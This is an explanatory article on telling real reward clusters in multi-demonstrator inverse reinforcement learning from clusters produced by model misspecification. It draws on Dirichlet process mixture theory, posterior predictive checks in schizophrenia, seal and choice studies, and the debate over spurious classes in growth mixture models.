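# Checking whether reward clusters among demonstrators are real or produced by model error

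## How a mixture of demonstrators is fitted, and how model error adds clusters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. An analyst records how a demonstrator, which may be a person, an animal or a program, behaves in an environment whose workings the analyst already knows. The analyst then searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, high for what the demonstrator seeks and low for what it avoids. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, mention that researchers have used IRL to infer taxi drivers' route preferences from GPS data and to estimate patients' preferences in order to time liver transplants from living donors.

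Early IRL methods mostly assumed that all the behaviour came from one demonstrator with one fixed reward function. Data from a real group of people usually violates that assumption. A demonstrator mixture model instead sorts the recordings into groups, called reward clusters, and fits a separate reward function to each. Sometimes these clusters correspond to types of people, such as cautious drivers and hurried ones. But extra clusters can also appear because the analyst made a wrong assumption about how people act on what they want, and the fitted output doesn't show which clusters arose this way.

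### From a reward function to the probability of an action

IRL usually describes the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now. A trajectory is a record of one demonstrator's states and actions, in order.

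Analysts usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of states and actions, instead of estimating a separate reward for every state. In the driving simulator that Choi and Kim used, six features recorded whether the car had hit another car, which of three lanes it was in, and which of two speeds it was driving at. Analysts then need to estimate only a short list of weights, r.

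For any candidate r, the analyst can compute Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s. It is the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow if the demonstrator acts as well as possible from then on. A flawless demonstrator would always take the action with the highest Q. Real ones do not, so the analyst also needs a behaviour model, an assumed rule that turns a reward function into action probabilities. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model:

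P(a | s, r) = exp(ηQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(ηQ(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s.

The number η sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action, and its inverse, 1/η, is the temperature. Given two actions whose Q values differ by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time at η = 1, more than 99% of the time at η = 5, and half the time at η = 0. Multiplying the action probabilities over every step of a trajectory gives its likelihood under r.

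*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example. On a five-by-five grid with puddles, a single recorded path takes a short route from start to goal and touches no puddle. The method tries to find the weights that make this path most probable, using a formula closely related to the one above. It gave the goal the highest weight and puddles a lower weight than dry ground. But the demonstrator may have missed the puddles by luck, since the grid has many equally short paths. Penalising puddles makes the recorded path more probable relative to the alternatives. The conclusion that the demonstrator dislikes puddles therefore depends on the behaviour model as well as the path.

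### Fitting several reward functions at once

A single trajectory often holds too little information to pin down a reward function, so Babeş-Vroman and colleagues pooled many unlabelled trajectories. Their algorithm starts with a fixed number of clusters, K, and alternates between two calculations. Given the current reward weights, it computes the probability that each trajectory belongs to each cluster. Given those probabilities, it re-estimates each cluster's reward weights from all the trajectories, weighting each trajectory by its probability of membership. They set the reliability parameter to 0.5 for every demonstrator. They noted that much of the earlier work on multiple experts made the opposite assumption, that experts share a reward function but differ in reliability. Both assumptions can explain much of the same behaviour, which is why it is hard to tell real reward clusters from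 those produced by model error.

Choi and Kim removed the need to choose K. Their model, DPM-BIRL, is a Dirichlet process mixture, a mixture with no fixed number of clusters in which every new trajectory may open a new one. It rests on an imagined process that produces the data:

1. Each trajectory receives a cluster. It joins an existing cluster k with probability proportional to n_k, the number of other trajectories already there, or opens a new cluster with probability proportional to a constant α, the concentration parameter. If eleven other trajectories sit in clusters of eight and three, and α = 1, the twelfth joins the larger cluster with probability 8/12, joins the smaller with probability 3/12, and opens a new one with probability 1/12.
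2. Each new cluster draws its reward weights at random from a prior distribution. Choi and Kim use an independent normal distribution for each weight.
3. The demonstrator produces the trajectory by following the Boltzmann model with the cluster's reward weights.

Fitting runs this process backwards, from trajectories to clusters and rewards. It uses a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, an algorithm that proposes random changes and accepts or rejects them based partly on how well they fit the data. For each trajectory in turn, the sampler proposes a cluster using the rule in step 1, and draws fresh reward weights if the cluster is new. It always accepts the move if the proposed reward function makes the trajectory more probable than the present one does, and accepts it half the time if the trajectory becomes half as probable. The sampler then shifts each cluster's reward weights slightly in a direction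 that improves the fit, plus some random noise, again with a chance of rejection. After many rounds, the record of accepted states approximates the posterior distribution, which is the probability of every possible grouping and set of rewards given the data. In simulations with known groups, the sampler came close to recovering them.

The sampler assigns individual trajectories to clusters, and the data don't identify who produced each one, so two recordings of the same person can end up in different clusters.

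DPM-BIRL fits separate reward weights for each cluster, but all clusters share one η, one discount factor and one list of features. It can therefore represent differences between trajectories, beyond those due to chance, only as differences in reward.

### How an error in the behaviour model becomes a cluster

Suppose everyone in a study values a prize within reach at 1 and a prize four steps further on at 2, and they differ only in patience. For a person with γ = 0.9, the far prize is worth 2 × 0.9⁴ = 1.31 now, and they tend to go for it. For a person with γ = 0.8, it is worth 0.82, and they tend to take the near one. An analyst who fixes γ at 0.9 for everybody cannot fit the second person's choices with the true rewards, but can fit them perfectly by setting that person's value for the far prize to 1.25. The fitted mixture then has two clusters, and the analyst wrongly reports that some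 people care less about the far prize. A wrong temperature can cause a similar error, because a noisier demonstrator looks like one with weaker preferences under a shared η.

The second group in this example is a spurious cluster, a reward cluster that exists only because the behaviour model is wrong. The cause is misspecification, which means that no setting of the model's parameters matches the process that produced the data. Here the demonstrators share one reward function but have two discount factors, which the model cannot represent.

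If demonstrators have exactly two levels of patience, two clusters may be enough to absorb the error. If patience varies smoothly from person to person, two clusters fit better than one, three fit better than two, and there may be no natural stopping point. The penalty for an extra cluster limits the number of clusters, but it grows slowly. For the simple mixtures studied in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026), the rates imply that each further component with D parameters lowers the model's log evidence by about (D + 1)/2 × log n, where n is the number of observations. The benefit of an extra cluster that absorbs some misfit grows in proportion to n.

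Suppose there are six reward features, and model error lets an extra cluster improve the fit by 0.05 units of log-evidence per trajectory. The penalty for the extra cluster is about 16 units at 100 trajectories and about 32 at 10,000. The total improvement is 5 units at 100 trajectories, which is less than the penalty, and 500 units at 10,000, which far exceeds it. A model error too small to add a cluster in a pilot study can therefore add one in a large study.

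Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, proved a general result of this kind for finite mixtures whose prior gives some probability to every possible number of components. If the data come independently from a distribution that no finite mixture of the assumed components matches exactly, the posterior probability of any particular number of components, including the true one, goes to zero as the data accumulate, so the estimate never settles on a number.

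The theorem needs two conditions:

- The prior must give some probability to mixtures arbitrarily close to f₀, which in practice means that enough components can approximate the truth as well as one likes.
- The family of components must be well behaved in three respects. Similar parameters must give similar distributions. Different finite mixtures must never produce the same overall distribution, a property known as mixture-identifiability. And parameters that run off to extremes must give distributions that either flatten out or collapse into spikes.

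Gaussian components with unknown mean and covariance satisfy the second condition, so the theorem covers some of the most widely used mixture models. The theorem holds because the posterior concentrates on distributions ever closer to f₀ as the data grow, while for any number k, some region around f₀ contains no mixture of k or fewer components. As the posterior moves inside that region, the probability of k components goes to zero. Capping the number in advance does not help much, because the posterior then typically concentrates at the cap, even a generous one.

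The theorem does not apply to DPM-BIRL as it stands. Cai and colleagues proved it for finite mixtures and only conjecture that it holds for Dirichlet process mixtures. The theorem also requires identifiability, which fails here because adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged, so different reward functions can produce identical behaviour. But the trade-off between a gain that grows with n and a penalty that grows with log n does not depend on these technical points, and it seems reasonable to expect the number of reward clusters to grow in the same way whenever the behaviour model is somewhat wrong and the data are plentiful.

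The drift appears in real data. Cai and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures to nested subsets of two gene expression datasets. One had 3,008 cells from mouse cortex and hippocampus, with 558 measurements per cell, and the other had 203 samples of human lung tissue, with 1,543 measurements per sample. On 100 mouse cells, the posterior concentrated on the number of cell types that biologists recognise. On larger subsets it moved to higher and higher counts. It looked well concentrated at every size, so a researcher with 3,000 cells would have reported a wrong number with no less confidence. The lung data behaved the same way, and the posterior matched the recognised number of types only on the smallest subsets.

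Simulations can rule out the possibility that larger samples are revealing real subtypes, which is hard to exclude with living tissue. When Cai and colleagues generated data from a single Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, the estimated number of Gaussian components kept rising as the sample grew from 50 to 10,000. The estimate stayed at one when the data came from a single Gaussian. In another test, they drew 99% of the data from two Gaussians and 1% from a Laplace distribution, and the estimate still rose with sample size.

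### Too many clusters from a correct model

Dirichlet process mixtures can also find too many clusters even when the behaviour model is correct, and the remedies differ from those for misspecification. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency*, studied a very simple case. All the data come from one standard normal distribution, the components of the fitted mixture are normal with the correct variance, and the concentration parameter α is fixed at 1. As the amount of data grows, the posterior probability that there is one cluster goes to zero.

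This happens because there are many ways to split off a small cluster. With n observations, there are n ways to put a single one in its own cluster. Each has a tiny probability, but their combined share of the posterior does not shrink as n grows, and this alone keeps the probability of one cluster from exceeding about 74% in the limit. Splitting off two or three observations adds more. The contribution from clusters of size k is proportional to 1/k, and the sum of 1/k over all sizes grows without limit.

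Later results make this problem much less serious. Ascolani shows that, with a correct likelihood and a fixed α that is large enough, the number of clusters grows roughly like α log n, as it does under the prior. At α = 1, the prior average is about five clusters for 100 observations and about ten for 10,000. But the share of observations that fall outside the K true groups shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, which is on the order of 1% for 10,000 observations. On this view, the extra clusters hold few observations and the grouping is otherwise sound, so the raw number of clusters is a poor summary of it.

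A second reply is to put a prior on α and let the data inform its value, as most practitioners already do. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that the posterior for α then approaches zero as data accumulate, so new clusters become less likely and the estimated number of clusters converges to the true number. *CliPS* (Malsiner-Walli, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Grün, 2026) cites this as showing that Dirichlet process mixtures can estimate the number of clusters consistently once α has a prior. However, the general version of the theorem covers only components that are zero outside a bounded interval, such as uniform or truncated normal distributions, with centres so far apart that the components do not overlap. People's reward functions are unlikely to meet these conditions.

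Miller and Harrison recommended another repair, a finite mixture with a prior on the number of components, which is consistent when the component family is right. Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, found over-counting in a wider class of priors, and showed that an existing procedure for cleaning up the clusters after the fit gives a consistent estimate for some of these models too. These consistency results all assume a correct likelihood. Cai and colleagues showed that the kind of finite mixture Miller and Harrison recommend diverges under misspecification, and Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues expect that even a small misspecification would probably make their own cluster count grow to infinity. Miller and Harrison's follow-up, *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015), gives a similar warning,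 using recordings of several neurons as an example. There is a true number of neurons, but the form of each neuron's signal is far from clear, and much the same is true of groups of demonstrators.

*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) compares the two causes at a realistic sample size, and the component model changed the number of clusters more than the prior did. The comparison used the ten most variable genes in the mouse data, which covers 3,005 cells of seven known types. The mixture was either finite, with a prior on the number of components, or a Dirichlet process with a prior on α. The components either let the genes correlate within a cell type or forced the correlations to zero. With correlations allowed, the most probable number of clusters was eight under both priors. With correlations forced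 to zero, it was 16 for the finite mixture and 18 for the Dirichlet process.

Chaumeny and colleagues also tried the standard ways of condensing many posterior samples into one representative grouping. A well-chosen method removed the small surplus clusters that come from the Dirichlet process, but not the clusters caused by the wrong component shape, probably because those were substantial pieces of real groups. In a simulation with four true groups, one of which had correlated measurements, the simpler model covered the correlated group with four overlapping components, and the most consistent summary method usually reported seven clusters. Discarding tiny clusters is therefore unlikely to catch this kind of error.

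A wrong model tended to split true groups but leave the boundaries between them roughly in place, which is somewhat reassuring. It is less reassuring in IRL, where each fragment gets its own reward function, which people can easily interpret as a distinct set of goals. A cluster count close to the true number is also weak evidence that the clusters are right. The better model found eight clusters against seven known types, but they agreed only modestly with the biologists' labels, scoring 0.38 or less on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

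Some statisticians have tried to build tolerance for model error into the fit. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, proposed a modified posterior that does not require the model to match the data exactly. In their example, symmetric Gaussian components are fitted to two groups with skewed distributions. The ordinary posterior describes the data better but uses several more than two components, which hides the two large groups. The modified posterior is meant to recover them. *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures* (2024) argues that a tolerance set for the whole mixture does not guarantee a meaningful number of components, and sets it for each component instead. Both methods require someone to choose how much misfit to tolerate. In IRL, that means deciding in advance how wrong the behaviour model is, which is usually the thing in doubt.

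The alternative is to fit the mixture as usual and then test the clusters, which can be done in four main ways. A posterior predictive check simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the observed data on some statistic, such as the spread of reaction times. Held-out-demonstrator prediction scores the fitted model on the behaviour of demonstrators whom the analyst left out of the fit entirely. Refitting on simulated data generates behaviour from a fitted model, fits the mixture to that behaviour, and compares the resulting clusters with those in the model that generated it. Sensitivity analysis repeats the fit under other assumptions about temperature, discount factor or features to see which clusters remain.

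## Reaction times in schizophrenia: a posterior predictive check that exposed a wrong mixture

If a fitted model is roughly right, data simulated from it should resemble the data that the analyst collected. A posterior predictive check turns this idea into a procedure. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, trace it to work by Guttman in 1967 and Rubin in the early 1980s. They think of the simulated data as the results that would appear if someone ran the same experiment again tomorrow, with the same unknown parameter values. The check has four steps:

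1. Draw one set of parameter values, θ, from the posterior distribution. Using a random draw instead of the single best estimate carries the uncertainty about the parameters into the check.
2. Use those values to simulate a replicate, an artificial dataset with as many people, and as many observations per person, as the real one.
3. Compute a test statistic T, such as an average or a spread, on the replicate and on the real data.
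4. Repeat this for N draws, often 1,000 or more, and find the share of replicates in which T is at least as large as in the real data.

That share is the posterior predictive p-value:

p = (1/N) Σ I[T(y_rep,i) ≥ T(y)], where y is the real data, y_rep,i is the i-th replicate, and I equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not.

A p-value near 0 means that almost every replicate had a smaller T than the real data, and one near 1 means that almost every replicate had a larger T. Either way, the model fails to reproduce that feature of the data. The p-value is not the probability that the model is true. In *Model Checking and Model Improvement*, Gelman and Meng treat values between about 0.05 and 0.95 as reasonable and see almost no practical difference between 0.001 and 0.00001. They care more about the size of the misfit, since an extreme p-value may reflect a discrepancy too small to matter.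 *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) notes that the p-values also tend to be conservative because the model is tested on the same data it was fitted to.

The statistic may depend on the parameters as well as the data. The analyst then computes T(y, θ) and T(y_rep, θ) with the same draw of θ and compares them. In IRL, analysts often need this version because whether an action was a mistake depends on the inferred reward.

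### A model that gave every patient the same lapses

Belin and Rubin (1995), in *The Analysis of Repeated-Measures Data on Schizophrenic Reaction-Times Using Mixture-Models*, studied 30 reaction times from each of 17 people, 11 without schizophrenia and 6 with it, in a simple visual tracking experiment. The patients were slower on average, and some had far more variable reaction times. Psychological theory at the time attributed this to slower reflexes, which affect every trial, and lapses of attention, which affect only some.

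Gelman and Meng built a Bayesian mixture model around this theory, using the logarithm of each reaction time:

- Each person i has a typical log reaction time α_i. These values follow a normal distribution, whose mean is higher by β for patients.
- For people without schizophrenia, the log times scatter around α_i with variance σ².
- For patients, each trial has probability λ of being a delayed one, which adds τ to the log time. Delayed and undelayed trials have the same variance σ².

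The two components of this mixture are types of trial, not types of person. All six patients share λ and τ, much as all the demonstrators in Choi and Kim's model share one temperature and one discount factor.

A plot of the data cast doubt on that assumption because two patients looked much less variable than the other four. To see whether chance could explain this, Gelman and Meng computed the standard deviation of each patient's 30 log times and used the smallest, largest and average of the six values as test statistics. In the real data these were 0.11, 0.58 and 0.30.

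They then simulated 1,000 replicates. Hardly any had a smallest standard deviation as low as the observed 0.11 or a largest as high as the observed 0.58, so the p-value was within 0.001 of 1 for the smallest and within 0.001 of 0 for the largest. The model's predictions for both were off by about a factor of two. For the average standard deviation, the p-value was an unremarkable 0.72.

The model failed because it gives every patient the same expected variance, σ² + λ(1 − λ)τ². At the median estimates, λ = 0.12 and τ = 0.85, the delays alone contribute a standard deviation of about 0.28 to each patient's times. A patient would have between three and four delayed trials out of 30 on average, and only a 2% chance of having none. Random differences in the number of delays make some patients more variable than others, but by much less than in the real data.

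The average passed because σ², λ and τ are estimates of the patients' overall variability, so the fit had already matched it. Gelman and Meng expected this and included the average only for comparison. A researcher who had checked nothing else would have kept the model. A useful check needs a statistic that the fit could have missed, and differences between individuals are an obvious choice for a model that treats people as alike.

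### The repair and what it left open

Gelman and Meng, following earlier work by Belin and Rubin, added two parameters. One is ω, the probability that a patient is prone to attentional delays at all. The other is a separate variance for delayed trials. The estimates moved a long way:

| Quantity | Original model: median (95% interval) | Expanded model: median (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| λ, chance of a delay on a trial, for a patient prone to delays | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.18) | 0.64 (0.46 to 0.88) |
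| ω, chance that a patient is prone to delays | fixed at 1 | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.84) |
| τ, size of the delay on the log scale | 0.85 (0.74 to 0.96) | 0.42 (0.21 to 0.60) |
| β, general slowing of patients on the log scale | 0.32 (0.17 to 0.48) | 0.24 (0.07 to 0.43) |

Under the original model, all patients have rare, long lapses that multiply reaction time by about 2.3. Under the expanded model, only roughly half the patients have lapses, but they have them on most trials, and each lapse multiplies reaction time by about 1.5. The two models' intervals do not overlap for either λ or τ. The estimate of general slowing changed much less, so the model error mainly distorted the conclusions about attention.

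In a second check, the p-values for the smallest and largest standard deviations were 0.98 and 0.03, and the p-value for the average was 0.81. The first two had improved but were still close to 1 and 0. Some improvement was to be expected, since Gelman and Meng had added the new parameters to fit these statistics.

The repaired model assumes a hidden division between patients who are prone to delays and those who are not. The failed check showed only that the patients differ in variability by more than the original model allowed, not that this division exists. If each patient had a personal rate of lapses, varying smoothly across patients, the model would also predict a wider range of standard deviations, without distinct types. Gelman and Meng's chapter does not fit that alternative, and data from six patients could hardly decide between the two. The interval for ω, from 0.24 to 0.84, leaves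 open whether a small minority or a large majority of patients are prone to delays. The expanded model also has a new variance parameter, which may account for some of the better fit.

Gelman and Meng ask that every new parameter have a clear substantive meaning. A group of patients without attentional lapses meets that standard, but so would a smoothly varying lapse rate. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes more generally that a failed check may give the analyst limited guidance on how to build a better model.

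Pauler, Escobar and colleagues faced the same choice when modeling eye movements in schizophrenia. In *Mixture models for eye-tracking data*, they also worry that a poorly fitting finite mixture will produce spurious subgroups. They propose a continuous mixture instead, which handles the extra variability by inflating the variance, without dividing people into types. They found that the two kinds of model become harder to tell apart as the finite mixture gains components.

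By contrast, Rubin and Wu (1997), in *Modeling Schizophrenic Behavior Using General Mixture Components*, used posterior predictive p-values to decide whether their eye-tracking model needed all its components. The p-values suggested that it did, and Rubin and Wu considered them alongside scientific parsimony when choosing a final model. But this kind of evidence is conditional on the rest of the model. A component that only compensates for an error elsewhere in the model will also look necessary, because removing it worsens the fit.

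### Individual differences among seals and survey respondents

Ecologists face a related problem when some animals have many more offspring than others, because luck alone could produce large differences even if every animal had the same chance of breeding each year. In *Use of posterior predictive checks as an inferential tool*, Chambert, Rotella and Higgs (2014) used breeding records from 1982 to 2011 to check whether luck was enough to explain the differences among female Weddell seals in Erebus Bay, Antarctica.

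They compared three models, all of which allowed for a seal's age, the year and whether it had bred the year before. The first assumed no other differences between seals. The second gave each seal its own constant tendency to breed, drawn from a normal distribution. The third, the most complex, let that tendency differ between normal and adverse years. The test statistics were the standard deviation and maximum, across seals, of the number of pups and of the longest unbroken run of breeding years. The table gives the share of 10,000 replicates that reached the observed value of each statistic.

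| Statistic | No individual differences | Constant differences | Differences that depend on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pups, standard deviation | 0.007 | 0.489 | 0.108 |
| Number of pups, maximum | 0.115 | 0.468 | 0.296 |
| Longest breeding run, standard deviation | 0.001 | 0.441 | 0.089 |
| Longest breeding run, maximum | 0.032 | 0.347 | 0.184 |

Luck alone produced too little variation. As with the reaction times, checking only averages would have missed the problem, because the p-values for the average number of pups and the average breeding run were between 0.29 and 0.45 under all three models. Leaving out individual differences also hid the fact that breeding in one year lowers a seal's chances of breeding later. This effect appeared once the model allowed seals to differ.

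The good results for the model with constant differences are weaker evidence than the failure of the simplest model. Chambert and colleagues simulated each seal's history from the breeding tendency the model had estimated for that seal, so the simulated histories already contained much of the observed variation. The study is good evidence that seals differ, but it gives no reason to sort them into types, because the tendencies varied continuously.

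*Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the problem of reward clusters, because it tests both a choice rule and the assumption that people are alike. Participants saw a picture of a target food and chose the most similar item from three or four others. Under the model, the probability of choosing item k is proportional to exp(s_k), where s_k is the item's similarity to the target. This has the same form as the Boltzmann model, with s_k in place of ηQ. It implies that the relative odds of choosing two items do not depend on the other options, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

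The choices violated this property. In two questions that both offered a kiwi and a raspberry, adding a strawberry shifted choices towards the kiwi, while adding a pear shifted them towards the raspberry. A check based on the total squared difference between predicted and observed choice counts gave a p-value of 0.041 for questions the researchers designed to provoke such effects, and 0.0056 for questions with randomly chosen items.

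People's judgements may really shift with the alternatives, which would make the choice rule wrong. Or the participants may come from several groups that each obey the rule with different similarity scores, since pooling such groups can also violate independence. To test for such groups, Corrêa and colleagues measured how surprising each participant's answers were, given the pooled shares of answers: I = −Σ log(pooled share of the chosen answer). Their test statistic was the gap between the highest and lowest I. With 148 participants the p-value was 0.0315, which suggests that people differ. Without one outlier it was 0.27, and the researchers concluded that the population was fairly homogeneous and the choice rule was at fault.

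That conclusion may be right, but the statistic could miss groups that matter. If half the participants nearly always choose one answer and the other half nearly always choose another, the pooled shares are about 50% each. Both answers are then equally surprising, so all participants get about the same I and the check passes despite two sharply different groups. Correlations between a person's answers to different questions would be more likely to reveal such groups.

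Consumer research usually assumes that tastes vary continuously. Many choice models give each consumer personal weights for price, brand and other attributes, and assume that these weights follow a multivariate normal distribution across consumers. Gilbride and Lenk (2010) applied posterior predictive checks to this assumption in *Posterior predictive model checking*. The checks can reveal that the weights are more skewed or more bunched together than a normal distribution allows, but dividing consumers into discrete groups is only one possible way to fix the model.

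### Choosing statistics for demonstrators

To apply the same procedure to a demonstrator mixture model, an analyst can draw one set of clusters and rewards from the posterior, simulate trajectories with the Boltzmann model, and compare them with the recorded ones.

The analyst has to choose which model to check, because a mixture with enough clusters may have absorbed the error that the analyst is looking for. For example, a mixture with a shared η can reproduce noisier demonstrators perfectly by giving them a cluster with the same rewards on a smaller scale, since halving every reward weight has the same effect as halving η. Every check on that mixture will pass, even though the cluster is spurious. Checking the model without the suspect cluster is more informative. The analyst can see which statistics fail, then compare adding another reward function with letting the temperature or discount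 factor vary in the behaviour model. *The Posterior Predictive Null* (Moran, Cunningham and Blei, 2021) describes a related check that tests a model against data simulated from a rival.

The analyst must also decide whether to simulate the same demonstrators again, keeping each one's inferred cluster, or to simulate new ones, drawing their clusters from the fitted proportions. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, compared these approaches in a different kind of model, testing the replicates against held-out data. Replicates that reused what the model had inferred about each observation gave badly calibrated p-values even when the model was correct, because they left out variation between samples. Simulating new demonstrators therefore seems better for questions about how much demonstrators differ.

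Four statistics look useful for separating differences in reward from errors in the behaviour model.

Suppose 20 demonstrators make 200 choices each and take a clearly inferior action 10% of the time on average. If they all have the same error rate, luck alone gives their individual rates a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If half err 5% of the time and half err 15%, the standard deviation is more than 5 points, though the average is still 10%. A spread in these rates well above that of the replicates therefore suggests that temperature varies. But people with different goals will also seem to make mistakes when the analyst judges them all by one reward function, so the spread is most informative for actions that are bad under every plausible reward function, such as driving into a wall. If the excess spread appears only where plausible goals conflict, a difference in reward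 is the better explanation.

In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action depends only on the current state, so the previous action should not matter once the state is known, whatever the reward function. An analyst can check, for each demonstrator separately, whether an action is more likely in a given state when it was also the previous action. If it is, and the replicates show no such pattern, habit is a likely cause, although the state description may also lack something that the demonstrator can see. Pooling the demonstrators would spoil this test because people who want different things each tend to repeat their own preferred actions, so the pooled data would show repetition even if nobody acted from habit.

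If a demonstrator's reward function and temperature are fixed, they should behave the same way each time they return to a state, apart from chance. If low-value actions become rarer during a recording, the demonstrator is probably still learning. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) examines such learning using simulated demonstrators whose rewards and learning rules the researchers know. If low-value actions become more common, fatigue is more likely. A steady move from one prize to another could also mean that the reward itself is changing, for instance because the demonstrator has had enough of the first prize. In a mixture that groups trajectories rather than people, these changes can also split one learner's early and late recordings into separate clusters.

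**Choices between immediate and delayed reward.** A model with γ fixed at 0.9 can imitate the impatient person with γ = 0.8 by lowering the value of the far prize from 2 to 1.25. With η = 5, both versions choose the far prize about 29% of the time when it is four steps further on, but they differ at other delays. When the far prize is only one step further on, the real person chooses it 95% of the time and the imitation 65%. At eight steps, they choose it about 3% and 9% of the time. If most of the recorded choices involve a four-step delay, the fitted cluster will match those choices closely and miss the others, so the share of far choices at each delay is a good test statistic. If that share changes too slowly with delay in the replicates, the discount factor is probably wrong. If the replicates match the data at every delay, a difference in how much people value the far prize becomes more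 plausible.

This last statistic needs recordings in which the delay varies. If every choice involves four steps, the two explanations predict the same behaviour, so no check can separate them and the analyst needs new recordings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of ambiguity for IRL in general.

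## Growth curves in psychology: one population reported as several, and the dispute over whether checks can tell

Psychologists who follow the same people for years often ask whether they develop along a few distinct paths. A study of problem behaviour might report one class of people in whom it stays high, another in whom it starts late, and a third in whom it fades. The usual tool is the growth mixture model, which is built much like a demonstrator mixture model. Each person i has a starting level a_i and a rate of change b_i, and their measurement at time t is:

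y_it = a_i + b_i·t + e_it, where e_it is random error.

Each class has its own average starting level and rate of change. Within a class, people's starting levels and rates are normally distributed around those averages, and the errors are usually normal too. Like the Boltzmann model in IRL, the normal distribution is an assumption about how individuals vary around what their group has in common. If it is wrong, extra classes can compensate for the poor fit.

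### How a little skew becomes a second class

In 2003 the psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran simulated non-normally distributed repeated measurements from a single population and fitted growth mixture models to them. Solutions with several classes scored better on the standard fit criteria than the correct one-class solution. The estimates within each class were largely uninterpretable, and they could obscure real relationships between a predictor and people's growth or produce false ones.

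A small skew is enough to produce this result. Suppose people's rates of change follow the curve made by mixing 80% of a normal distribution centred on 0 with 20% of one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curve has a single peak and a slight skew of 0.37. It could describe two types of people, or one population with a somewhat longer tail on the fast side. The best-fitting single normal distribution has a log-likelihood only about 0.015 lower per person than the two-part mixture, but with 1,000 people the difference adds up to nearly 15.

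Researchers often use one of three criteria to decide whether an improvement like this justifies another class:

- **The Bayesian information criterion (BIC)** charges ½ log n units of log-likelihood for each extra parameter. If the classes share a variance, a second class adds two parameters, its mean and its share of the population, so it costs about 6.9 units at 1,000 people. In this example, BIC would typically prefer two classes once the sample passed about 400.
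- **The sample-size adjusted BIC** replaces n with (n + 2)/24, which lowers the cost to about 3.7 units at 1,000 people. It would start to prefer two classes at around 100.
- **The bootstrap likelihood-ratio test** simulates datasets from the fitted one-class model and finds how often a second class improves the fit as much as it did in the real data. Its statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, or about 29 here. A single normal population of this size rarely produces a value above 10, so the test would reject one class.

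Guerra-Peña and Steinley later used simulations to test these criteria in growth mixture models, including under kinds of non-normality that earlier studies had not tried. They found that the criteria can select spurious classes when the measurements are non-normal. This can happen even when the measurements are normal, if the model includes a non-normal predictor that does not change over time.

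The bootstrap test compares the real data with data simulated from a single normal class. A small p-value is therefore evidence against that model, but it doesn't show whether the wrong assumption was that there is only one class or that the class is normal. The failed check on the reaction times likewise left open whether the patients came in types.

One remedy is to give the classes a more flexible shape. *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* (Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues, 2020) compared four shapes on simulated growth data: the normal, the skew normal, the t and the skew t, which allows both skew and heavy tails. Only the skew-t model kept the rate of false extra classes below 0.05. But a single skewed class could also fit the 80/20 curve above very closely, so a researcher using such a model might miss the two types if they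 were real.

Another option is to transform the data. *Identifying typical trajectories in longitudinal data* (2020) reports models fitted to body mass index, which is known to be skewed, and then to its logarithm. The one-class model fitted much better on the log scale, but the best growth mixture model still had four classes. The largest class had a very similar trajectory on both scales, although its share fell from 88% to 75%. The other classes changed, and the log-scale model separated people who had started with moderate values. The largest class therefore looks fairly secure, but the smaller ones depend on the scale, which a study using only one scale could not have detected.

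### Muthén's answer and the limits of outside variables

Bengt Muthén, a statistician who did much to develop growth mixture models, answered that researchers need not rely on the fit criteria alone. They can also run further statistical tests and look at variables outside the growth curve, such as possible causes of class membership and later outcomes that the classes ought to predict. A class that has its own causes and consequences is more believable than one that merely improves the fit. Bauer and Curran replied that the available checks may be unable to distinguish a mixture of normal groups from one non-normal group. They added that a wrong model can describe the data and predict well without explaining how the data arose.

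On the growth data alone, Bauer and Curran are right, as the 80/20 curve shows. Any possible dataset is equally probable under "two normal groups" and "one population with this skewed curve", so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however much data the researcher collects. Both will pass a posterior predictive check or both will fail, and they will predict new people equally well. A researcher can still prefer one, but only for reasons outside these data. Statistical tests seem to distinguish them only because they compare the two groups with a narrower alternative, a single population that must be normal.

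Outside variables help more, but they can still fail to distinguish two classes from a single population. Suppose that 10% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group later drop out of school, and that the rate of change has no effect on dropping out within each group. People with a rate of 0 almost all belong to the slow group, so 11% of them drop out. The figure is 18% at a rate of 1, 36% at a rate of 2 and 47% at a rate of 3. The classes predict an important outcome, as Muthén would want, but a single population in which the risk of dropping out rises along this same S-shaped curve would produce identical data.

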